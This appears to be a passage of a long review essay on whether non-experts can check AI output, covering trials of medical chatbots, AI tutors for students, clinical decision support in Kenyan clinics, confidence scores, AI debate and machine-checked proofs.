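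The true share is probably smaller. The scoring didn't penalise wrong conditions, so someone who listed every condition the chatbot mentioned would have scored about 69%. Some participants may not have realised this, and a flat payment of £2.25 gave them little reason to write a long answer.

Still, there is little sign that users chose well among the chatbots' suggestions. Bean and colleagues found that the chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, compared with about 34% if they had picked at random from the suggestions. Many users left out a right answer, whereas the consultants in the BCG brand case over-relied on AI and accepted a wrong one.

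The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely to see what went wrong. In 16, the user's first message left out important information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned any further symptoms. One user with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations they started with a correct answer and added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others they focused on an unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia".

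These causes can be hard to separate. Two people asked GPT-4o about the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, and both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but they also note that only one had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign that a doctor would have asked about. The advice to lie down was poor even without that detail, because the other symptoms can also mean meningitis.

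Users who were good at checking the chatbot's suggestions might have rescued some of these conversations by noticing that none of them fitted. One Llama 3 user did so after the chatbot misinterpreted the pain of a kidney stone. But even medical training may not be enough to check AI output well. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with AI diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone.

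### What a patient can check

A programmer can run AI-written code to see whether it works, but patients have no similar way to test medical advice. They usually don't know which other conditions cause the same symptoms. Waiting to see what happens is slow and sometimes dangerous, and it can mislead because many symptoms go away by themselves. Suppose 99 of every 100 people with a certain kind of headache would recover with rest, and the other one has bleeding in the brain. If a chatbot told them all to rest, the advice would seem right to 99 of them, and the other one might discover the mistake too late.

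Patients can catch some errors. One chatbot gave a British participant part of an American phone number and then Australia's emergency number, and a patient could reject both without medical knowledge. Another participant seems to have checked more cleverly, by holding back some information and later using it to test the chatbot's suggestions. People were also more confident, on average, when they had chosen the right action, so they had some sense of when they might be wrong. But others judged the answer by how it sounded, including one who wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

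People couldn't tell from using a chatbot how little it had helped them. GPT-4o users were more willing than the comparison group to recommend chatbots to friends or family for medical purposes, even though they had been worse at naming relevant conditions.

### Telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones

Other researchers have asked lay readers to judge medical answers directly. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected patients' questions and doctors' replies from an online health forum. They had an AI answer the same questions, and four physicians rated the AI's answers for accuracy.

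In one experiment, readers guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each reply, and were right about half the time, no better than chance. In another, readers rated the AI's low-accuracy replies about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' replies, and many said they would follow the advice. Readers could tell little from the style, because the accurate and inaccurate replies didn't differ significantly in length, tone or readability.

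One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. The AI replied that surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. That answer sounds suitably cautious, and a reader who has never heard of the condition has no way to tell that the patient was asking about the wrong operation.

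The results are less alarming than the paper's title suggests. An AI reply counted as low-accuracy if most of the physicians answered "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate, so some of the low-accuracy replies may not have been clearly wrong. The doctors' replies were informal forum posts, which readers found harder to understand than the AI's. Readers rated the AI's accurate replies above the doctors' and its inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors', which suggests they could to some extent tell accurate AI replies from inaccurate ones.

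Participants in a later survey showed more of this ability. In *But it sounded confident* (2026), Denecke and Gabarron asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 chatbot replies about five common health problems. Ten replies were accurate and five were inaccurate, one for each problem.

| Problem in the inaccurate reply | Judged inaccurate | Neutral | Judged accurate |
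| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heartburn | 77% | 12% | 11% |
| Child with a high fever | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Rash | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Chest pain | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| Headache with visual disturbance | 42% | 23% | 36% |

People did best on heartburn and worst on chest pain and headaches with visual disturbance, where a mistake could be far more harmful. But each problem had only one inaccurate reply, so some errors may have been more obvious than others. Denecke and Gabarron also decided which replies were accurate without having a clinician confirm their judgments. Because they asked people directly about accuracy, the results probably overstate how often people would notice an error in ordinary use.

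There was no clear difference in trust between people who rated their own health literacy more highly and others. That result covers only overall trust, so it doesn't show whether they were better at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion, much as Blanchard and colleagues found for general warnings.

Distrust also leads people to reject accurate advice. Across the whole survey, people rejected 58% of the inaccurate replies and 14% of the accurate ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 replies, of which 100 are inaccurate. At these rates, readers would reject 58 inaccurate replies and about 122 accurate ones, so about two-thirds of the rejected replies would be accurate. That share would rise if the chatbot became more accurate and readers stayed equally suspicious. This could be one reason people in the Oxford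 trial discarded so many correct suggestions.

### Newer models and chatbots that ask questions

Newer models have replaced all three that Bean and colleagues tested. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), OpenAI says its current models answer health questions much better. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the trial's researchers replies that studies suggest patients still have the same problems when they use newer models to decide how urgently they need care.

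Some evidence on newer models comes from tests without human users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* covers a health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers collected 960 responses by varying 60 written cases. The tool recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. For some patients whose breathing was about to fail, it recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours.

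*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues in reply that the way researchers pose the cases affects how often a model seems to fail. More recently, Xiao, Liao and colleagues tested three models on patients' questions about breathing problems (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). GPT-5.5 did best, but all three underestimated the urgency of some cases.

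Even excellent results on such tests wouldn't show that patients benefit. When Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with an AI playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients and real people also did well on different scenarios.

A chatbot that asks better questions could recover some of the answers lost during the conversation. Doctors rely heavily on asking patients about their symptoms and history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

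For *SymptomAI* (2026), Breda, Yousif and colleagues at Google randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to consult one of five versions of a chatbot about their own symptoms. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible conditions.

The researchers measured accuracy among the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a clinician. They counted a chatbot as correct if its top five suggestions included that diagnosis. The four interviewing versions were 28% more accurate on average than the user-led one. The two that used standard medical questions were right 78% of the time, and the two that chose their own questions were right 72% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The diagnoses were self-reported, and the comparison couldn't include people who never saw a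 clinician about their symptoms.

Breda and colleagues attribute the poor results in the Oxford trial largely to users who gave incomplete or misleading information. But more than half of the right answers were lost after the chatbot had mentioned them, and better questions wouldn't necessarily prevent that. *SymptomAI* scored the chatbot's list, not what the user concluded from it. A user who sees five possible conditions still has to decide which to take seriously, and Oxford participants struggled even with two or three. *SymptomAI* therefore suggests that interviewing users can narrow the part of the gap caused by poor information, but it didn't measure the part that arises after the chatbot answers.

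*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes another Google chatbot, which asked clarifying questions in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for an ordinary version. People found it more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but that doesn't show its answers were more accurate, since GPT-4o users in the Oxford trial were also keen to recommend chatbots.

In the online publication 2 Minute Medicine, Xi (2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of an AI tool for assessing symptoms. Patients were less uncertain after using it and made more appropriate use of health services. These results are more direct evidence of benefit to patients than a chatbot's accuracy, although patients who change their plans may be following good advice without being able to judge it.

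*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tests a less demanding use, in which a chatbot helps people prepare for a medical appointment. The researchers ask participants two weeks later whether the visit matched their expectations and whether they used the topics they had prepared. A clinician can correct a wrong idea that a patient brings to an appointment, but someone who uses a chatbot to decide whether to seek care at all may never get that correction.

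## Students with unchecked, guarded and tutor-checked AI

Teachers, like clinicians, can correct mistaken ideas that people got from a chatbot. Teachers can also act earlier, by giving the chatbot the right answers or checking AI-written material before students see it.

But copying a correct answer, which may be enough to do an employee's job, may teach a student nothing. Checking AI output can protect students from its errors, but not from failing to learn because they copied the answer.

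### Plain GPT-4 and a guarded tutor

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of two versions of GPT-4 with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. The school places students in ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to plain GPT-4, a guarded GPT-4 tutor or no AI. An earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the trial in detail.

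Four 90-minute mathematics sessions took place in autumn 2023. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without AI, books or notes. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The practice problems and the exam both counted towards students' grades, so students had a reason to get the practice problems right as well as to learn from them.

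Plain GPT-4 received the text of each problem and an instruction to help the student solve it. The guarded tutor used the same model, but teachers had also supplied a correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes. It was instructed to give hints and never the full solution.

| | No AI | Plain GPT-4 | Guarded tutor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice score | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Later exam score, without AI | 32% | 27% | 32% |

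Plain GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. That 17% drop was about 5 percentage points, though the data are compatible with a drop of about 1 to 10 points. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores almost unchanged. Its safeguards seem to have prevented the harm, but the extra success in practice produced no detectable learning.

Students with plain GPT-4 did not think they had learned less than students without AI, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they actually did.

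### Copying wrong answers

Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked plain GPT-4 for the answers to the practice problems. It was right 51% of the time, used a wrong method in 42% of its answers and made an arithmetic slip in 8%. GPT-4 was much more reliable on some problems than on others, so the researchers could see what students did with bad output.

Compared with having only books and notes, access raised the practice score by an estimated 36 points on a problem that GPT-4 always got right. On a problem where it always used a wrong method, the estimates imply that access lowered the score by about 9 points (0.362 − 0.448 = −0.086). Both figures come from a line fitted across all the problems, so they are less certain than the overall pattern.

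Students knew arithmetic well, so they should have caught the AI's arithmetic slips more easily than its wrong methods. But the slips lowered practice scores about as much as the wrong methods did, which suggests that many students copied the answers without working through them. Their messages to plain GPT-4 support this, since the most common opening message was a request for the answer and many other students just pasted in the question.

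A high-school student could have done some of these checks. In one problem, students had to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The answer is 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. To check that this line goes through the point, a student only has to substitute the coordinates: 2(−2) − 3(3) + 13 = 0. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were either unable to detect the errors or unwilling to make the effort, but the trial can't show which.

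Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign that GPT-4's errors of method taught students wrong methods. If they had, students should have done worst on exam problems that matched the practice problems GPT-4 got wrong. The researchers therefore attribute the exam loss mainly to students using GPT-4 as a "crutch" and missing out on practice. Their estimates imply that even an error-free GPT-4 would have lowered exam scores by 3.5 points, about two-thirds of the total loss. But that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect, so errors may have mattered more than the researchers think.

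The trial provides little evidence that unchecked AI harms weak students most. With plain GPT-4, students whose earlier grades were below the median gained about 18 points in practice sessions, compared with 10 for the rest. On the exam, they lost about 4 points and the others about 7, a difference that could be due to chance. Copying may explain why weaker students gained more in practice sessions, because students who hand in the same AI answer get the same mark however well they know the subject.

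The guarded tutor combined two protections. The teachers' solutions made its feedback more reliable, and the hints made copying harder. To separate their effects, researchers could give another group a chatbot that shows the teachers' full solutions. Those students could trust the answers but still copy them. If copying is the main problem, they would do nearly as badly on the exam as the students with plain GPT-4.

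Students may learn more from other guarded designs. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes an online experiment with a tutor that stepped in when a learner made a mistake, instead of waiting for a question. The tutor guided learners to correct 64% of their errors. The researchers had predicted no benefit for learning, but they concluded that this made practice effective.

### When a plain chatbot helped

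Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that an ordinary chatbot can improve learning. They gave 210 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students chosen at random could use GPT-4o, without guardrails or training. All the students then took a test without AI.

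Students allowed to use AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher (63% instead of 56%). About two-thirds of them used it, mostly to explain concepts. They probably saw fewer errors than the Turkish students, because a chatbot is more reliable on the basics of a well-known topic than GPT-4 was on those mathematics problems. But some of the gain may not be learning, since students who had been allowed AI also broke the test rules more often.

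The average gain lasted until a second test a week later, but students with low grades lost almost all of theirs. Their gain was the largest at first, at 0.40 standard deviations, and fell to 0.03. Students with high grades gained little at first and more by the second test. The first test alone would have suggested that the gap between weaker and stronger students had narrowed. The groups are small, and nothing in the experiment links the fading to undetected errors, so weaker students may just have forgotten more.

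### Study materials checked by a tutor

Dang and Nguyen studied a course where students had much less to check. In 2024/25, a lecturer on a compulsory first-year economics course at a British university used Google's NotebookLM to turn slides and readings into weekly podcasts, lists of frequently asked questions (FAQs) and study guides with quizzes. NotebookLM generates material from documents the user uploads. A graduate teaching assistant whom the students knew from tutorials compared everything with the course documents, and rewrote prompts or regenerated sections where the output was vague or didn't fit the course. Students received the material labelled "AI-generated and academically verified".

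The course included these materials only in its second half, on macroeconomics. The first half covered microeconomics without them, and the previous year's course had none in either half. The course had 85 students in each of the two years, and one exam gave up to 50 marks for each half.

Dang and Nguyen used a difference-in-differences design. They calculated how much macroeconomics marks changed between the two years. That change could reflect a harder exam or a weaker year group as well as the materials, so they subtracted the change in microeconomics marks.

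| Average mark out of 50 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Macroeconomics (AI materials in 2024/25) | 34.12 | 34.85 | +0.73 |
| Microeconomics (no AI materials) | 35.87 | 34.26 | −1.61 |

The estimated effect is 0.73 − (−1.61) = 2.34 marks. Most of it comes from the fall in microeconomics, and the rise in macroeconomics could easily be due to chance. The materials helped only if macroeconomics marks would otherwise have fallen too.

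With only one earlier year to compare, nobody can check whether marks in the two halves normally rise and fall together. The same examiner wrote both years' papers at the same time, which makes it less likely that one half became much harder than the other. But students may have spent more of their revision time on macroeconomics because it had new podcasts and quizzes, which would raise their macroeconomics mark and lower the other without any overall gain in learning. Dang and Nguyen point out that students who did well in one half became more likely to do well in the other, the opposite of what they would expect if students had taken revision time from one half to spend on the other. That change could be due to chance, and they accept that their data can't rule out such a shift in revision time.

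### Gains at the bottom

The average does not show where the marks changed. In British universities, 60% is the boundary for an upper-second-class degree, which many employers require. On this exam, the boundary was 30 marks out of 50.

| Students with fewer than 30 marks | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Macroeconomics | 20 of 85 | 9 of 85 | −11 |
| Microeconomics | 6 of 85 | 16 of 85 | +10 |

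The changes differ by 21 students out of 85, or 24.7 percentage points. Again, nearly half of this gap comes from microeconomics results getting worse. The materials had no clear effect on the share of students reaching 70%, the boundary for a first.

About three-quarters of the average gain came from the bottom fifth of marks, which rose by 8.9 relative to microeconomics (a fifth of 8.9 is about 1.8, out of 2.34 overall). The lowest marks in one year and the next belonged to different students, so the comparison doesn't follow weak students over time. It also doesn't show that those who improved had used the materials.

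Dang and Nguyen tested whether a few very low marks in 2023/24 could have produced the whole result by removing that year's lowest macroeconomics scorers and repeating the analysis. Without the bottom eight, the average effect fell from 2.34 marks to 1.41, an effect small enough to be chance. The effect at the 60% boundary fell only to 19.9 points and remained statistically significant. A student with 15 marks lowers the average much more than one with 29, but both add one to the count of students below 30.

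Passing this test strengthens the boundary result, but doubts remain about revision time and about using microeconomics as the comparison. The 2023/24 macroeconomics marks also had a standard deviation of 7.1, compared with 4.3 to 5.0 for the other three sets of marks, so the year before the checked materials looks like the unusual one. If that was just a bad year for weaker macroeconomics students, the low marks might have recovered without any podcasts.

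### Was it the checking?

Dang and Nguyen's explanation is that the tutor's checks reduced the judgement burden, the work of screening AI output. Suppose an AI study guide defines inflation slightly differently from the lecturer. A strong student sees at once whether the difference matters, while a weak one has to search the slides, may still be unsure, and has less time left to learn the material. The burden is heaviest for students who know least, and a tutor who checks the guide first removes most of it.

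Students' comments fit this account. One said the label meant "I could focus on understanding rather than fact-checking". Others trusted the assistant rather than the AI, and one became more critical of the material. The comments come from a researcher's notes on conversations with 36 students, and nobody can match them to exam marks.

The main objection is still that the extra material might have helped by itself, as Dang and Nguyen concede. A student working in a second language can pause and replay a podcast but not a lecture, and quizzes help people remember what they have studied. Strong students may have needed neither, in which case the extra material would have raised the lowest marks most, even if the assistant had approved every draft without reading it.

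The study lacks a group that received the same material unchecked. With enough classes, researchers could randomly give some the AI's first drafts, some the corrected versions and some nothing. If the judgement-burden account is right, weak students would gain much less from the drafts than from the corrected versions. If they gained equally from both, the extra material itself would explain the gains. Dang and Nguyen also suggest varying the label while keeping the content the same, to test whether students benefit from the corrections or from the reassurance.

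How much checking can matter depends on how wrong the drafts are. Dang and Nguyen call the first drafts "usable but not releasable", which could mean they contained false definitions or merely unfamiliar terms. In another trial, human checkers had very little to correct. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, reports on this trial of 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Human tutors read every message that an AI mathematics tutor drafted and could change it before the pupil saw it.

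The tutors approved 76% of the 3,617 drafts with at most one or two characters changed, and found only five factual errors. They stepped in most often because the AI kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience. The AI already had the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it, so much of the checking had happened in advance, as with the guarded tutor in Turkey. Pupils got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time after help from the supervised AI and 60.7% of the time after help from a human tutor alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial didn't test unsupervised AI, but the tutors found so few errors that fact-checking can't have contributed much to pupils' results.

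Learners miss most of the mistakes an AI tutor makes. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025), people learned from a chatbot that made factual errors. They also had an online textbook and search engines, and could earn a small bonus by reporting a problem. According to Stevens News, they had about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, though some may have noticed errors without reporting them. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures to too much trust, mental overload and a preference for short-term gains.

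So the value of a tutor's check probably varies widely between AI products. Even a small benefit would be worth having, because producing and checking the economics course's materials took only about half an hour a week, or two and a half hours over five weeks. If each of the 85 students had spent ten minutes a week checking the same materials, they would have spent 14 hours a week in total and probably caught fewer errors. The risk is that materials will still be labelled as checked after the checking has become careless. Dang and Nguyen recommend keeping a record of what the tutor checked and changed.

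### Skill with AI and help for novices

If nobody checks the output for students, skill at using AI might matter more than knowledge of the subject. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) call this skill "AI interaction competence". It covers writing precise prompts, filtering and verifying the answers, and refining them through further questions.

One study recruited 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT. The others could use textbooks, videos, other people or anything else except a language model. Everyone took a test beforehand and an exam afterwards. They could bring one page of notes to the exam, and the top tenth earned an extra $150.

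The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the exam and the comparison group averaged 48%. Twenty people dropped out of the comparison group and nine dropped out of the ChatGPT group. This makes the 8-point gap less reliable, because the people who stayed may have differed between the groups.

Competence with AI predicted which students gained from ChatGPT, whereas university grades and scores on the first test did not clearly do so. Students who knew little about the subject gained more than the others if they were skilled with AI, and much less if they weren't. This is close to what we would expect if the ability to check AI output decides who benefits, and it would explain why studies that rank people by baseline performance get mixed results.

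But Anand and Idan are unclear about how they measured competence. They list it among the things students assessed in themselves, and later write that they inferred it from behaviour. The measure also combines prompting with verifying, as the German apprentices' self-ratings did, so a student who asks good questions and believes every answer could score fairly well.

Anand and Idan also tested ways of helping novices, who were students who got fewer than eight of the 15 questions right on the first test. They randomly divided the novices with ChatGPT into four groups. The first had ChatGPT alone, the second also had a map of the main topics and the order to study them in, the third had to study an extra hour a day, and members of the fourth could study together. Results for three of these groups show little benefit from extra time.

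| Novices using | Average exam score | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT alone | 38% | 22 points |
| ChatGPT and a topic map | 45% | 14 points |
| ChatGPT and an extra hour a day | 37% | 22 points |

With the map, scores were higher and closer together, and the students least skilled with AI seem to have benefited most. Both results are only weakly significant, meaning chance alone would produce differences this large between 5% and 10% of the time. The map gave novices a list of what to ask about, which they may have needed before they needed a way to check answers. It didn't check any of ChatGPT's answers, though the list would also help novices notice when an explanation had left out a topic.

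Anand and Idan recommend 60 to 90 minutes of training in prompting and verification, which they say can raise the performance of the weakest users. None of their groups received such training, so the experiment provides no evidence that it works. Researchers could test it by training some novices, giving all of them a chatbot with planted errors, and comparing how many errors the trained and untrained novices caught and how much they learned.

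## How to deploy AI to people who cannot check it

Until someone shows that training can turn novices into competent checkers, an organisation that gives AI to people who can't judge its output needs another way to check it. A tutor can approve study materials before students see them, and a developer can build expert practice into the tool, as at the American software firm. The organisation can also use a second AI, software, a paid expert, or signals about which answers to doubt.

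### AI that checks the person's work

At Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, clinicians decide what to do and an AI checks for mistakes, the reverse of the usual roles. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship but often no senior colleague to consult.

Whenever an officer finishes part of a patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, a tool called AI Consult sends the record to GPT-4o and shows a coloured signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow offers a note the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a warning the officer has to acknowledge, but the officer can still leave the decision unchanged.

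This arrangement limits the damage a bad AI answer can do. If the AI misses a mistake, the patient is no worse off than without it, unless the tool has made the officer careless. A false alarm does harm mainly if the officer acts on it. But the arrangement only suits people who can already do the job, so it wouldn't help a patient alone at home.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 officers whom Penda had randomly assigned to have the AI tool with 49 assigned to work without it, across nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which officers had the tool, looked for errors in the records of 5,666 visits. The rates in this table are calculated from the reported reductions and the number of visits it took to avoid one error.

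| Visits with an error in | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The doctors judged care from written records, so better notes may have made some of it look better than it was. They also often disagreed about what counted as an error. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and helped analyse it.

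The doctors found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the tool's final signal on treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. The colours were informative, but an officer who took green to mean the treatment was correct would often have been wrong by the doctors' standard.

A later trial tested whether patients got better. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed almost 9,700 patients of 103 officers for two weeks. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering from a missed diagnosis. After the researchers adjusted for differences between officers and clinics, the AI group had an estimated five or so fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from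 13 fewer to one more. They had planned for a much larger effect, a halving of the failure rate.

Expert reviewers again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher when officers had AI, so the tool probably improved officers' decisions, but any short-term benefit to patients was small. A trial of this size can't measure rare successes. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one officer, Njeri, credits the tool with helping to find a heart defect in an infant who would otherwise "have just gone home".

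Officers often didn't fully follow good warnings. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts, and the experts rated 92% as mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72% of cases.

Penda had already found a partial remedy. In the first weeks of the earlier study, officers with AI finished 35% to 40% of visits with a red warning unresolved, about the same as in the other group, where the tool ran but nobody saw its warnings. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the officers, and told each officer how their rate compared with everyone else's. The share of visits with unresolved warnings fell to about 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the other group. Treatment errors were 13% lower with AI after the coaching began, but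 only 4% lower before it, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda had also made the software faster in the meantime, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

The model cost about four cents per patient in the later trial, less than the 15 cents per patient that officers with AI saved on antibiotics. The four cents excludes staff time for coaching and for adjusting the alerts. In early testing, the tool showed a red warning whenever an officer took a less complete medical history than the model's threshold required, and Penda had to relax the threshold so that officers wouldn't learn to ignore the warnings.

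### Signals that show where to look

Confidence scores and citations are supposed to make checking easier by directing people to the answers most likely to be wrong. They may be most useful to people who already know the subject. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* describes a study by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie of 79 small and midsize firms using AI accounting software. The software suggests a category for each transaction and gives a confidence score. Experienced accountants were more likely to step in when confidence was low, and they gained more from the software.

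According to Stanford GSB, junior staff were more likely to accept suggestions that the software had flagged as uncertain. The researchers, quoted by CFO Dive, say more cautiously that accountants with less experience may follow low-confidence suggestions or may use the software too little. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) reports that more experienced accountants used the software more for categorising transactions and less for accruals, which involve deciding which period a cost or payment belongs to.

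Accountants' experience wasn't randomly assigned, and senior staff may also have had different clients and easier transactions. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if the ability to check AI output decides who benefits from it. A low score can warn a junior accountant that a payment may be in the wrong category, but it doesn't show which category is right.

An imperfect score can still save an organisation with competent reviewers a lot of work. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran AI models on six kinds of financial paperwork task, such as extracting the terms of a fund and reconciling balances, and calculated how much of the output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors to 1%.

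| Version of the tool | Share needing review | Setups that stayed within 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives answers only | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Also cites sources and states its confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| Also checks its own answers | 44% | 16 of 20 |

Without a confidence score, a reviewer has no basis for skipping anything. Ahuja warns against the self-checking version because it failed to keep errors within the limit, but it failed in only one more setup than the version without self-checking. Confidence scores were also nearly useless on one task, summarising long documents. The calculation involved no human reviewers and counted every reviewed error as caught, so a firm that gave the 49% to a novice to review would miss many more errors.

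Organisations can also use the confidence score to decide whether a person or an AI checks each output, so that users never have to interpret the score. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested how well an AI fact-checker and ordinary online workers checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences and the workers about 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right about only 60.5%, while the workers' majority verdict was right about 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

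Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the workers could also see web pages and quotations that the AI had found. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict didn't help. The workers did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly but worse on those it had got wrong. The benefit of the quotations disappeared in a later round, after the workers had become better at checking facts without help.

Other research also supports showing people evidence instead of conclusions. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers about documents faster when they could see either relevant passages or an AI explanation. But those who saw explanations relied on the AI more and missed errors when the explanation supported a wrong answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that people may also trust an answer more when it cites a source, even if the source barely supports it. A citation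 is also of little help to someone who can't understand the cited page.

Stated confidence may have little effect on what people do. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that it did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 400-person experiment that tested disclaimers, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. They conclude that making AI advice harder to accept can change how much people rely on it without helping them tell good advice from bad.

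### AI critics and debates

A non-expert could also ask an AI what to check. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested this with 106 freelancers, who answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also got six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

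The list didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, so anyone who had accepted all its answers would have done at least as well and saved about 16 hours of research.

Worse, people became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them. When they found nothing that contradicted an answer, many took that as support for it. Part of the problem was the list of questions, because experts thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards GPT-4's mistake. A newer model would probably write better questions, but a non-expert would still have to recognise that an obscure exception to a rule of evidence applied to the case.

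Reading an argument between two AIs may work better. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated for three rounds, each defending one of the statements. Reading the debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when people instead questioned a single AI, which defended the false statement half the time.

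Random guessing would have scored 50%. The starting figure was lower because Carro and colleagues made sure that about half of the participants held a false belief about the topic. Debate corrected some misconceptions, but people were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Groups reached 65% when the researchers combined their members' answers by weighted voting, but that requires several people to read each debate.

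For everyday questions, non-experts would do better to accept a good model's answer. GPT-5.2 chose the true statement in about 85% of cases before reading any debate. Debate is meant for cases where people can't assume the AI is trying to give the right answer. In those cases, even a modest improvement could be valuable.

Critics also fail if nobody checks their objections. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used AI models as judges and found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. When critics didn't help, the judges tended to summarise the objections without checking them.

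### Proofs and tests

Software can sometimes do the whole check. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A small, well-tested program checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules. Someone who understands none of the steps can run this program and see whether the proof passes.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, with versions for the proof checker Lean. This problem, open since the 1970s, concerns calculations that need too many additions and multiplications to be practical. Because Lean could check the proofs, other people could rely on the result without a specialist first confirming each line.

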